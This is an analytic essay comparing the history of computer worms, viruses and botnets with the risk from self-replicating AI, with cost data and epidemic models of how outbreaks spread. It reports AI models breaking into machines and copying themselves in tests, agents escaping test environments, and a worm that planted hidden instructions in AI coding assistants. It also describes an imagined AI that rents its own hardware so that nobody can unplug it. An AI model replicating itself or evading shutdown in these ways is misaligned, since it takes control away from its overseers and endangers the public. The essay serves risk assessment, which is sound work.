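# Computer worms, viruses and botnets as a guide to the risk from self-replicating AI

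## Worms, viruses, botnets and the argument drawn from them

Malware is software that acts on a computer against its owner's wishes. Some malware copies itself, and such programs have spread between computers since the 1980s. They have cost their victims a lot of money, but no country has collapsed because of one. Since researchers began to report AI models that copy themselves in laboratory tests, security specialists and writers on AI risk have looked to this history for guidance. Some conclude that self-replicating AI would be an expensive nuisance, while others think old malware is a poor guide to a program that can make plans.

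A virus copies itself by attaching to files or programs, and it usually needs a person to open them. The Concept virus of 1995 infected Microsoft Word documents. When someone opened one, Concept copied itself into Word's default template, and from there into documents that person saved later.

A worm copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Halstead and Righetti (2026) point out in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research centre GovAI, that many early worms depended on a click. They came as email attachments, and opening the attachment sent the worm to contacts in the victim's address book. WannaCry, a 2017 worm, needed no click. It used an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to gain control of a machine. The US National Security Agency had developed this exploit, and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked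 it that April. WannaCry's payload, the part of malware that does something other than spread, encrypted the victim's files. Halstead and Righetti call exploits as strong as WannaCry's "elite exploits". These need no action by the user, give high privileges and work on software that runs on more than ten million systems. Halstead and Righetti think the difficulty of developing one keeps less skilled attackers from launching worms like WannaCry today.

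A botnet is a set of infected machines controlled by a human operator. The criminals behind Mirai built theirs from devices such as home routers and internet-connected cameras. In 2016 they used it to flood Sony's PlayStation Network with traffic and, as Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* recounts, also hit Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic to the right addresses. Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and other sites went offline for many users in the United States and Europe. A worm can also be used to build a botnet, as Storm Worm was. Its operators used the infected machines to attack anti-spam websites and security companies.

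### The parts of a replicator

Five things about a replicator matter for the comparison with AI: how it gets in, what it copies, who chooses its aims, what resources it runs on, and how it survives attempts to remove it. WannaCry is a simple example. It got in through the leaked exploit and copied a small program that ran on ordinary Windows computers. Its creators fixed its aims before they released it, and the worm could not revise them. It ran on its victims' machines and electricity. It demanded ransoms, but the money was meant for the people behind it, and the worm could have gone on spreading if nobody had paid. It survived poorly because its code contained an accidental kill switch, which, according to Halstead and Righetti, halted the attack after seven hours.

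An AI replicator is an AI system that can set up running copies of itself on other machines without human help. Usually this means copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, along with a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (May 2026) described tests by the American group Palisade Research in which models broke into computers, copied themselves there and used the copies to attack more machines. Governments and laboratories had already treated this ability as a danger sign for some time. International statements on AI safety list it among the few lines that developers should not cross, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all placed it among the gravest risks they watch for. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security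 Institute, who call uncontrollable replication "a critical safety risk", published a suite of tests for it, RepliBench, in 2025. It covers obtaining resources, getting weights out of their owner's systems, setting up on new computers and persisting there, which correspond roughly to income, copying, entry and survival. RepliBench does not cover aims, because it tests what a model is able to do rather than what it would try to do.

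### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the malware argument runs as follows.

1. Self-replicating programs have spread widely for decades.
2. None of them has caused civilizational harm.
3. AI replicators are similar to those programs in the respects that matter. (This is the premise in dispute.)
4. So the risk of civilizational harm from AI replicators is low, unless someone shows otherwise.

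Civilizational harm here means mass death or a lasting loss of basic services across most countries. Laws and company policies on AI set much lower thresholds. California's SB 53 uses $1 billion in economic harm, and OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and of NotPetya, another 2017 worm, could plausibly have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. A worm could therefore be a catastrophe by SB 53's standard, and perhaps by OpenAI's, without making premise 2 false. Even someone who accepts the whole argument should still take AI worms seriously as an economic problem.

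The inference relies on a reference class, the group of past cases to which a new case is compared, and a base rate, how often an outcome occurred in that group. The observed rate of civilizational harm from malware is zero. Whether that rate applies to AI depends on premise 3, which requires that whatever limited the damage from malware would also limit the damage from AI replicators. Other differences between AI replicators and worms don't weaken the argument. If outbreaks ended because defenders only had to repair one flaw, then an AI system that finds a second flaw differs from a worm in a relevant way. If outbreaks stayed survivable because malware writers mostly wanted money and had no interest in general ruin, then the two cases must be alike in aims, and technical similarity is irrelevant.

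The conclusion's last clause, "unless someone shows otherwise", puts the burden of proof on whoever expects catastrophe. That is fair if the reference class is a good one, but it begs the question if the class itself is in dispute.

### Who argues this way, and how far

Few writers state all four steps of the argument. Most use only part of it, and they draw different conclusions from it. An early version appears in the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018), which described a scenario in which low-level algorithms gradually spread through the internet and take up ever more space and energy. The article stated confidently that these weeds would not end the world, but warned that they could slowly erode things everyone relies on, such as a working web.

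Chris Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, uses the record more carefully. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a future model might copy itself as insurance against hardware and software failures. It would then need computing power, storage, memory and the means to pay for them, which it could get through legitimate work, crime or taking over other people's machines. He cites internet worms as "prior art" for taking over machines. Early worms, he writes, could infect double-digit percentages of all computers on the internet within hours, limited only by the capacity of the machines they infected. Such outbreaks were common until the 2010s and then declined. Among his reasons are that exploits became valuable to spies and criminals, who had better uses for them than easily noticed worms, and that new operating system protections made some server software harder to break into. Vendors also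 patched faster, defenders organized to neutralize outbreaks as they happened, and the machines on the internet became less alike.

Rohlf adds an obstacle that applies directly to AI, which is that a model can't study a distant server the way it can study its own sandbox, where it has access to the surrounding code and environment. Human attackers also lack this access to distant servers, which is a large part of why they so often fall back on phishing or insiders. He judges the likelihood of autonomous replication "extremely low in the short to medium term".

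That claim is about whether replication will happen and leaves open how much damage would follow. Rohlf therefore supports the malware argument indirectly, by listing constraints, and does not need premise 2. He also acknowledges that nothing fundamental about the technology has changed to make worms impossible. Part of his case is out of date. He relied on the fact that no model in 2024 had the exploitation skill the scenario needs, but Halstead and Righetti report that models' ability to develop exploits improved dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Rohlf also doubts that the prospect of arrest would deter an AI agent, since "there is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers". This works against the comparison with malware. If fear of the police was one of the things that restrained malware writers, then by his own account an AI replicator would lack that restraint.

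*Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 post, comes closest to a direct statement about harm. It deals with agents that copy only a few small text files and use a commercial model to do their thinking. The post suggests that computer viruses are a closer comparison for these agents than AI systems that copy their own weights. Like the agents, viruses need a host, and they serve purposes ranging from mischief to profit. The post says viruses "aren't a civilizational risk", though people lose money, time and trust to them. Its example is Emotet, malware that was spreading again within a year of a 2021 operation in which police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests. The post predicts harms of the same order from text-file agents: cryptocurrency scams, phishing, spam and wasted computing power.

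But the post's author does not extend this reassurance to AI systems that copy their weights, arguing that on current designs a model capable of that would be advanced enough to make an AI takeover a real risk. Even for the text-file agents the likeness is partial, since viruses "lack agency and adaptability" and these agents have some of both. In a reply to a reader, the author put the chance of serious harm from these agents in 2026 below 20 per cent. A major reason was that only a few companies sell models good enough to run such an agent, so those companies could cut it off. That reason rests on the AI market of early 2026, not on any likeness to viruses, and the author expects the line between the two kinds of replicator to blur as models improve.

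In October 2026 Anthropic published research suggesting that small models may be only months from spreading by themselves across cheap household devices, which immediately revived the comparison with malware. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration", according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s and co-wrote a study of Mirai, told Engadget that AI is "not going to do new stuff". He expects it to change the economics between attackers and defenders by automating work such as adapting malware to a new type of chip, and he thinks old remedies such as patching and decent passwords will remain the right ones. But he says the system Anthropic tested is not a worm, because it splits a model across several devices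 instead of putting a full copy on each. He therefore accepts the comparison for defence but not for copying, which premise 3 allows.

People who warn of catastrophe also reason from malware. Anthropic's researchers based their estimate of how far an AI worm could spread on Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of off-brand Android TV boxes. The Herald's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) reports that they called the result rough because it rests on one type of gadget and one past botnet. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had written in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet "with a persistent botnet". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes him as warning of potentially hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more after that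 if AI grows more powerful without guardrails. One could accept the first figure, which is well short of civilizational harm, without accepting the rest.

### Two ways for the comparison to mislead

The record of malware may make AI replicators look safer than they are, partly because AI replicators can plan. Older worms exploited a fixed set of flaws, so an update that repaired those flaws protected every machine that received it. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, whose team built a prototype AI worm in June 2026, explains in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that an AI-driven worm can fit its attack to each device. He says that if it finds no software bug, it can exploit a reused password or a badly configured database. He adds that a human still has to launch the worm.

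Opinion is sharply divided on the goals of such systems. Vishal Misra of Columbia University says that the agents which broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 "did exactly what they were trained to do". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, is more worried about what a system might do to get round its rules. In Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), he describes one that rents its own hardware from a cloud provider so that nobody can unplug it. Such a system would need money to run, which WannaCry did not. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a replicator that could earn money by selling its services on a freelancing site.

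The same record may also make AI replicators look more dangerous than they are, because worms were tiny and ran on almost anything. Copying a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network", an expert says in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, because it can mean moving hundreds of gigabytes, which would look suspicious on a monitored network. The advanced chips an AI takeover would require are also in short supply, John Thickstun of Cornell University says in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*. In Anthropic's experiment, only one open-weight model (a model that anyone can download) managed to direct replication across the test network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. That model was more than a terabyte in size and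 had to run on a separate server because the target devices could not hold it.

The comparison can understate the danger in some ways and overstate it in others. An AI replicator might be much harder to keep out of a given machine than WannaCry was, but take days to copy itself where a worm took seconds. The limits of size and hardware apply to the models and devices of 2026, and Anthropic's researchers expect capable models to shrink and everyday devices to gain computing power. If that happens, the reasons for thinking that the comparison overstates the danger would weaken.

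## What the largest outbreaks infected and what they cost

Premise 2 of the malware argument, that no self-replicating program has caused civilizational harm, depends on the size of past outbreaks, which is hard to establish. Nobody kept a central count of infected machines, and most of the damage figures in circulation were published without a method. Most of the infection counts in the table below come from Halstead and Righetti. The Mirai count comes from the 2017 study that Michael Bailey co-wrote, and the Morris figures are rough guesses from the time. Where no careful cost estimate exists, the last column gives the range of published claims, not adjusted for inflation, collected in *Rewriting History* (2026) by Tom Johansmeyer, who researches the economics of cyberattacks at the University of Kent.

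| Outbreak | Year | How it spread | Machines infected | Payload | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | 1988 | Flaws in Unix network programs; guessed passwords | About 6,000 | None, but repeat infections overloaded machines | Guesses from $100,000 to $10 million |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | Email attachment | About 50 million | Corrupted documents; a later variant wiped drives | No credible figure; claims of $8–15 billion |
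| Code Red | 2001 | Flaw in Microsoft web servers | About 360,000 | Defaced websites and flooded chosen sites with traffic | No credible figure; claims of $2–2.75 billion |
| Slammer | 2003 | Flaw in Microsoft database software | Over 75,000 | None, but its traffic clogged networks | No credible figure; claims of $0.75–1.2 billion |
| Conficker | 2008 | Flaw in Windows | About 10 million | Built a botnet that never carried out a major attack | No credible figure; claims of about $9 billion |
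| Mirai | 2016 | Factory-set passwords on cameras and routers | About 600,000 at its peak | Flooded chosen targets with traffic | No credible figure |
| WannaCry | 2017 | Leaked NSA exploit | About 230,000 | Encrypted files and demanded a ransom | $1–4 billion, probably near the low end |
| NotPetya | 2017 | Ukrainian tax software, then exploits inside networks | About 670,000 | Wiped disks | $3–10 billion, probably near the high end |
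| Shai-Hulud and successors | 2025–26 | Stolen publishing rights in a software registry | Unknown | Stole passwords and keys; some versions wiped files | No estimate |

Infection counts should be compared with the size of the network at the time. The Morris worm infected six thousand machines in 1988, perhaps a tenth of the internet and a far larger share than any later worm reached. Johansmeyer (2024) grants in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* that the worm took the whole internet down, but adds that "there wasn't much internet to take down".

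### Johansmeyer's dataset

Halstead and Righetti build on a dataset that Johansmeyer published in 2024. It includes attacks that hit a significant number of companies and that at least one public source claims did more than $800 million of damage. Johansmeyer set no exact minimum for the number of companies, but more than ten would plausibly be enough, and more than 25 certainly would.

Twenty-one attacks since 1998 meet the rule, and Halstead and Righetti count 17 of them as worms. They leave out Stuxnet, also a worm, because they could not find a source for the $2.9 billion in damage that the dataset assigns to it. Only four of the 17 had a payload that damaged data. ILOVEYOU corrupted documents, SirCam (2001) could delete files under certain conditions, and WannaCry and NotPetya encrypted or wiped files. The other 13 did harm by clogging networks, sending spam, disabling antivirus software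 or flooding particular websites. There are therefore only four cases that show what a destructive worm can do, and two of them are more than 20 years old.

The damage figures are the weakest part of the dataset. Writing for The Loop, a political science blog, Johansmeyer gave a total of $310.4 billion, using a method that he said relied on judgment "to make the best of a bad situation". The total included $65.2 billion for SoBig and $66.6 billion for MyDoom, email worms from 2003 and 2004 respectively. Halstead and Righetti think both worm figures are substantial overestimates. None of the underlying sources shows its calculations, and many are consultancies or company blogs with something to gain from alarm. Estimates for a single worm can also differ enormously. At a US House of Representatives hearing in November 2003, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. One website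 put the damage from the 1999 Melissa worm at more than $1 billion, while the figure in the worm author's plea agreement was more than $80 million.

*Rewriting History* extends the list to 24 events and shows how thin the evidence is. Johansmeyer found 93 estimates in 20 sources, but for ten of the events he had only one figure or several copies of the same one. The estimates for SoBig fell into two groups, and he chose the higher because it included a figure from Mi2g, a consultancy that critics had accused of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. He oddly treats their criticism as a sign of the firm's credibility. One of his five estimates for NotPetya, $8 billion, comes from an off-the-cuff remark he made himself at an insurance workshop.

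The numbers may be far off. If MyDoom infected about 500,000 machines, as Halstead and Righetti estimate, damage of $66.6 billion would come to more than $130,000 per machine, for a worm that sent email and built a botnet. They estimate that NotPetya cost about $17,000 per machine, even though it wiped disks.

These faults matter less for the malware argument than one might expect, because most of the suspected errors overstate the losses. The 24 events add up to about $356 billion in 2025 dollars. Johansmeyer compares this with natural disasters, which caused about $320 billion of damage in 2024 alone. (*What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026), a set of slides, gives $635.8 billion for the same year.) If the worms actually cost less, the comparison gives more support to the view that worms are survivable. The dataset is good enough for that comparison, but not for establishing what any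 particular worm before 2009 cost.

It also seems good enough to show a trend. About 82 per cent of the losses occurred from 1998 to 2004, and when Johansmeyer added four recent events to his earlier list, the total rose only to $326.4 billion, according to The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*. Halstead and Righetti see no reason why exaggeration would have been worse in the early years, so they accept that major worms became rarer after 2005, mainly because security improved.

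### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, computers in Britain's National Health Service that were infected with the WannaCry worm displayed a red screen demanding $300 in bitcoin. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* describes the same message appearing in hospitals, banks and transport companies across 150 countries. The worm used EternalBlue, a leaked NSA exploit. Microsoft had already released a patch, but many organizations had not installed it. WannaCry reached about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours, with the number of infected machines doubling about every 1.2 hours.

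The worm had a simple kill switch. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact a gibberish web address, and it went on to encrypt the machine only if no live page answered. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found the address and registered it for a small fee, and from then on most new copies received an answer and did nothing. Some encryption continued at a much slower rate because certain firewalls and internet providers blocked the address, which kept copies on those networks from getting an answer.

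Why WannaCry's developers included this check is unclear. Hutchins has argued from other flaws in the code that the worm got out before they had finished it. Halstead and Righetti mention another possibility, that the developers wanted some control over how far it spread. The check made a large difference. Kryptos Logic, the company Hutchins worked for, claimed that the kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. The company had an interest in reporting a high number, and counting reinfections of the same machine inflates it, but even a tenth of that figure would have been several times the size of the actual outbreak.

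The cost of WannaCry is less certain than the course of events. Researchers have studied it closely only for the health service in England, where one study found losses of about £6 million in hospitals and specialist clinics, while the health department estimated £92 million. Halstead and Righetti extrapolate from the lower figure to about $1 billion worldwide, but say they have little confidence in the result. Their upper bound of about $4 billion assumes that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection. That is probably too high, since WannaCry did less damage to each machine and some victims could recover their files without paying.

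### NotPetya

Russian state hackers released NotPetya on 27 June 2017 as an attack on Ukraine. They got it into companies through M.E.Doc, a program that firms in Ukraine used for their taxes. Once inside a company's network, NotPetya used EternalBlue and other techniques to move from machine to machine. It made the whole disk unreadable, including the operating system, and showed a ransom note, but victims could not recover their files by paying.

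In Ukraine, NotPetya hit institutions that ordinary people depended on. One bank lost 90 per cent of its computers. The post office lost 70 per cent, even though it tried to shut its systems down once it noticed the attack. In one group of hospitals, almost every Windows machine went down. An official claimed that NotPetya had wiped a tenth of all the computers in the country and that half of those were beyond recovery.

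The attackers limited NotPetya's reach. Unlike WannaCry, it did not use EternalBlue to spread between organizations' networks. But it left Ukraine through the internal networks of international companies with offices there. The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation, and from there NotPetya nearly destroyed all of the company's data. One backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the worm arrived. NotPetya also infected every Windows system in an American hospital network and damaged companies in Russia. It reached at least 65 countries. About a quarter of the infections were outside Ukraine, and they may account for most of the cost.

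The best estimate of that cost comes from a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, which Halstead and Righetti examine in detail. Crosignani's team added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight large firms. They also compared those firms' customers with similar companies that had other suppliers, and found a further $7.3 billion in lost revenue. The total of $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars is about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. It may be too high, since some lost sales went to competitors or took place later. It may also be too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, and a rough correction for these omissions raises it to $17 billion.

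Halstead and Righetti also make a cruder estimate, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's statement that the attack had cost 0.5 per cent of the country's output, or about $1,100 per infected machine. Scaling this up for richer countries gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. They trust this estimate less because nobody can check the minister's number and because, in the same article, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations rather arbitrary. They settle on around $10 billion, the same as the White House's estimate.

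### How much worse 2017 could have been

WannaCry and NotPetya could have done much more damage with small changes. WannaCry could have omitted its kill switch. NotPetya could have used EternalBlue to spread between networks as well as inside them. Either could have used a flaw that had no patch yet. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage from such worst-case versions in four ways.

Their first method carries WannaCry's growth forward. With a doubling time of 1.2 hours and no patched machines in the way, the number of infections after *t* more hours is roughly

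230,000 × 2^(*t*/1.2).

In eight more hours, the worm would have infected about 24 million machines and, at the same cost per machine, caused $210 billion in damage. Thirteen hours would have been enough to infect all of the roughly 400 million computers with a vulnerable version of Windows, at a cost of $3.9 trillion. Halstead and Righetti don't believe the higher numbers. Growth slows as a worm runs out of new machines to infect and administrators pull systems offline. Damage also doesn't rise in proportion to infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to stop work, so losing the rest adds less.

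The second method applies the Ukrainian finance minister's figure of 0.5 per cent to the world economy and gets $408 billion. The third assumes that a global NotPetya would have destroyed 5 per cent of the world's two billion computers, and that each would cost $500 to replace. Halstead and Righetti give the result as $25 billion, but their inputs multiply to $50 billion. This estimate covers only hardware and leaves out lost business.

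For the fourth, they use scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019. In these, ransomware arrives by email, spreads through each company it enters and mails itself to everyone in the victims' address books. The mildest version encrypts about 30 million computers at 250,000 companies and costs $85 billion. The harshest also deletes backups, reaches 613,000 companies and costs $193 billion. Lloyd's assumed that the damage would cost about $2,600 to $2,800 per machine, much less than Halstead and Righetti assumed, and that the worm would reach less than 4 per cent of the world's computers.

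They base their worst-case figure of about $100 billion on these four results, and they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm released today. Microsoft reported that Windows 10 withstood both attacks much better than older versions did, and modern security software looks for suspicious behaviour as well as known code. A new worm would therefore have to be more sophisticated to be as successful.

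Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson had asked the same question in 2004, in *A Worst-Case Worm*. They modelled an attack on widely used Windows services with a highly destructive payload and speculated that it could do $50 billion or more in direct damage to the United States. That is more than $80 billion in today's money, and it covers only one country and excludes the indirect losses that make up most of the NotPetya estimate. The two results are close, given how much software changed between 2004 and 2017, but this is only modest support for either figure, since both depend heavily on guesses about how many machines a worm would reach and what each would cost.

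Halstead and Righetti use a figure of $81.7 trillion for world output in 2017. NotPetya's $10 billion is about 0.012 per cent of that, or what the world produced in a little over an hour. A loss of $100 billion would be 0.12 per cent, or just under eleven hours of output. The losses fell unevenly. If the minister was right, Ukraine lost about 40 times as large a share of its output as the world did.

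Larger figures come from a different kind of scenario. Johansmeyer discusses two that Lloyd's commissioned. In the first, from 2015, a cyberattack blacks out the north-eastern United States and costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. In the second, from 2023, an attack on the global financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years. He gives both little credence because they extrapolate so far from so little data. Even the larger loss is less than 1 per cent of world output a year. In both scenarios, the damage comes from the failure of a service that much else depends on, and the number of infected computers matters much less.

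### Shai-Hulud and the worms of 2025 and 2026

Johansmeyer's most recent event dates from 2024, so his list misses a revival of worms that began the following year. These worms spread through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages that programmers build into their own software. A package's maintainer needs a credential called a token to publish a new version. Shai-Hulud, which appeared in September 2025, stole these tokens. According to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*, the worm found every package that a stolen token could change, put a copy of itself into each and published the result as a new version. When other programmers installed that version, the worm searched their machines for more tokens.

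Early counts of infected packages rose quickly. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 on 16 September, including some from the security company CrowdStrike. A week later the US cybersecurity agency CISA put the number above 500 in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), and warned that the attackers were also after keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* gives more than 700 for this first wave and about 800 for a second. Versions circulating in November and December 2025 could also wipe data.

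Imitations and new versions followed in 2026. In February, researchers found a small worm in 19 packages whose names resembled those of popular tools. According to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026), it tampered with the settings of AI coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor so that its operators could give them hidden instructions to collect sensitive files. On 11 May, a group calling itself TeamPCP struck the widely used TanStack packages. Earlier waves had started from a stolen credential, but this time the attackers exploited a badly configured build system, and TanStack's own release process published the worm. A day later, the worm's source code appeared online, where anyone could adapt it.

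The May version also ran a background program that erased the victim's home directory if the victim revoked the stolen token, which is the normal first step after a theft. Antipov (2026), writing for the Russian site SecurityLab in *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём*, reported that the same trap turned up in October in an official package from the company Tensorlake.

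The summer wave may have been the largest, though its size is disputed. On 4 August Antipov (2026), in *Крупнейшая хакерская атака 2026 года*, reported about 1,000 infected packages with two billion downloads. Twelve days later Antipov (2026), in *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm*, reported 444 packages with two billion downloads a month, apparently for the same campaign, which researchers call ChainDrop. The download counts measure how popular the packages normally are. They include repeated downloads by automated systems, and many will have been of clean versions, so the number of infected machines must be far smaller.

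Defenders have stopped individual waves quickly but have not eliminated the worm. Another attack in May used one hijacked account to publish 639 malicious versions in an hour before it ended. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that the same file returned 111 days later in four packages and passed the malware scanner that npm had introduced in the meantime. In February, Help Net Security still called such worms rare, but by October Trent (2026) thought they had become ordinary, as described in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*.

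These worms are hard to compare with those of 2017. Researchers can count the infected packages in the registry, but nobody knows how many machines ran the code. There is also no credible estimate of the cost, and much of the harm may come later, when criminals use the stolen keys. Still, the revival weakens the case that worms belong to the past. WannaCry and NotPetya relied on exploits, which are expensive and scarce, but Shai-Hulud spread without one because programmers install updates from people they trust.

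### Stuxnet and the missing cases

Stuxnet is the only well-documented worm known for breaking machinery. The United States and Israel built it to sabotage an Iranian nuclear facility at Natanz, where it damaged the centrifuges that enriched uranium. It may have set Iran's nuclear programme back by several months.

Stuxnet took far more preparation than an ordinary worm. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates of $3 million to $20 million, in 2005 dollars, for the malware and its six or seven exploits. EternalBlue, by comparison, probably cost the NSA between $100,000 and $1 million to develop. The whole Stuxnet operation cost between $1 billion and $2 billion, because its planners also needed spies and mock centrifuges to test the code on. Most of the money thus went on understanding and rehearsing an attack on one site. The payload activated only when it detected the Siemens control systems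 used at Natanz, so copies that landed on other computers broke nothing. An attacker who wanted to do the same to power stations or waterworks in many countries would presumably have to repeat much of that work for each type of plant.

The costs of malware that stays within computers look small beside those of wars, partly because it leaves buildings, roads and factories intact. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* compares worldwide losses from major cyber events with the first year of the war in Ukraine, which caused about $100 billion in physical damage. Cyber losses have reached that level in only one year, more than two decades ago, and only according to inflated estimates for worms such as SoBig.

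Johansmeyer finds "no world- or society-changing cyber attack" in 25 years of data, and premise 2 holds on this evidence. Worms have cost companies billions of dollars, locked hospitals out of their records and nearly destroyed the data of one of the world's largest shipping lines, but no country has permanently lost its basic services. No worm on record has reached as many machines as ILOVEYOU with a payload as destructive as NotPetya's, or done physical damage at many sites at once.

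## How malware spreads and why outbreaks stop growing

Worm outbreaks grow and level off much as epidemics do, and researchers describe them with a model from epidemiology. The model shows which quantities determine how far a worm spreads, and therefore what must have changed when major worms became rare after 2005.

### The standard model

Suppose that *N* machines have the flaw a worm exploits, and that *I* of them already carry the worm. At the start of an outbreak, each infected machine infects *b* others per hour. Later, some of the machines it hits already have the worm. If it picks targets at random, it wastes a fraction *I*/*N* of its hits this way and makes only *b*(1 − *I*/*N*) new infections per hour. All the infected machines together make *I* times that number. Meanwhile, owners clean infected machines at a rate *c*, which removes *cI* of them per hour. The number of infected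 machines therefore changes at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *bI*(1 − *I*/*N*) − *cI*.

An infection lasts 1/*c* hours on average, and an infected machine can infect *b* others per hour. Multiplying the two gives the reproduction number, *R* = *b*/*c*, which is the average number of new infections that one infected machine causes before someone cleans it, as long as nearly all the other vulnerable machines are still uninfected.

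Early on, *I*/*N* is close to zero and the equation reduces to d*I*/d*t* = (*b* − *c*)*I*. Its solution is exponential growth, with a doubling time of ln 2/(*b* − *c*), where ln 2 is about 0.69. If *R* is below 1, owners clean machines faster than the worm infects them, and the outbreak dies out. If *R* is above 1, the outbreak grows until new infections only just replace the ones that owners remove. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the level at which this happens:

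*I* = *N*(1 − 1/*R*).

The worm levels off at half of the vulnerable machines if *R* is 2, and at 90 per cent if *R* is 10. This version of the model assumes that a cleaned machine can be reinfected, which is possible if the owner removes the worm without installing the patch. If owners install the patch, *N* shrinks and the outbreak eventually ends.

In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted a simpler form of the equation, without a clean-up term, to the Code Red worm. On 19 July 2001, each infected web server initially found about 1.8 others per hour. The worm switched itself off at midnight, after finding most of the servers it could infect. When it restarted on 1 August, the rate was about 0.7. The worm's code had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that administrators had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers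 in the 11 days between.

Patching thus slowed the spread as well as reducing the number of machines that could be infected. A worm that tries random addresses finds victims in proportion to how many there are, so a smaller *N* lowers *b* and therefore *R*. Fixing half of the vulnerable machines halves both the number a worm can reach and the rate at which each copy finds them.

### Slammer

Slammer, the 2003 worm that attacked Microsoft database software, was so simple that three numbers are enough to estimate its speed. It sent itself to random internet addresses, of which there were 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, recorded about 75,000 infected machines, which makes roughly one vulnerable machine per 57,000 addresses. They also found that each copy made about 4,000 attempts per second on average in the early phase. A copy would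 therefore have found a new victim about every 14 seconds:

*b* = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2³² ≈ 0.070 per second.

Nobody was cleaning machines in the first few minutes, so *c* was effectively zero and the doubling time comes to 0.69/0.070, or about 9.9 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), a preliminary report by Moore and colleagues, gave the actual doubling time as 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one.

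The agreement is slightly weaker than it looks. The same report estimates that each copy infected about seven machines a minute and treats this as equivalent to doubling every 8.5 seconds. But 8.5 seconds is roughly the average time between one copy's successive infections (60/7). In the exponential model, seven infections a minute means doubling about every six seconds, because new copies start infecting other machines straight away. A chart in the printed version of *Inside the Slammer Worm* gives a fitted rate of 6.7, apparently per minute, which implies nearly the same doubling time. If six seconds is right, there were probably more than 75,000 vulnerable machines. About 125,000 would account for the faster doubling. That is plausible, since Moore and colleagues regarded their count as a minimum because errors in Slammer's random number generator kept some copies from ever contacting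 the addresses the researchers were monitoring.

On any of these figures, Slammer was too fast for people to stop. If it doubled every ten seconds, one copy would become 75,000 in a little over 16 doublings, or less than three minutes. The real worm reached its peak of 55 million attempts per second after about three minutes. At their early rate, 75,000 copies would have made 300 million attempts per second, but by then they were competing for bandwidth, which the model leaves out. Slammer had infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

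To keep *R* below 1, administrators would have had to clean each machine infected by Slammer within about 14 seconds on average. Many sites started blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved their networks, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine. Microsoft had released a patch months earlier, and the number of machines still without it limited how far Slammer could spread.

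### Faster worms

Slammer spread about a hundred times as fast as Code Red because it fitted into a single 404-byte packet. Code Red had to open a connection to each target and wait for a reply, while Slammer could send copies as fast as the network would carry them.

Staniford and colleagues had already described faster designs. A randomly scanning worm spends most of its time on its first 10,000 or so infections, but an attacker could avoid this delay by preparing a list of 10,000 to 50,000 likely targets. Each copy would pass half of its remaining list to the next machine it infected, so the worm would work through the whole list within seconds. Adding a way for copies to coordinate their scanning gives what they called a Warhol worm, which could infect most vulnerable machines in a few minutes to an hour. A flash worm, which carries a list covering the entire internet, might need only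 tens of seconds. In 2004 they and David Moore simulated a flash version of Slammer, which reached 95 per cent of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds, according to the abstract reproduced in *The math behind Flash Worms*.

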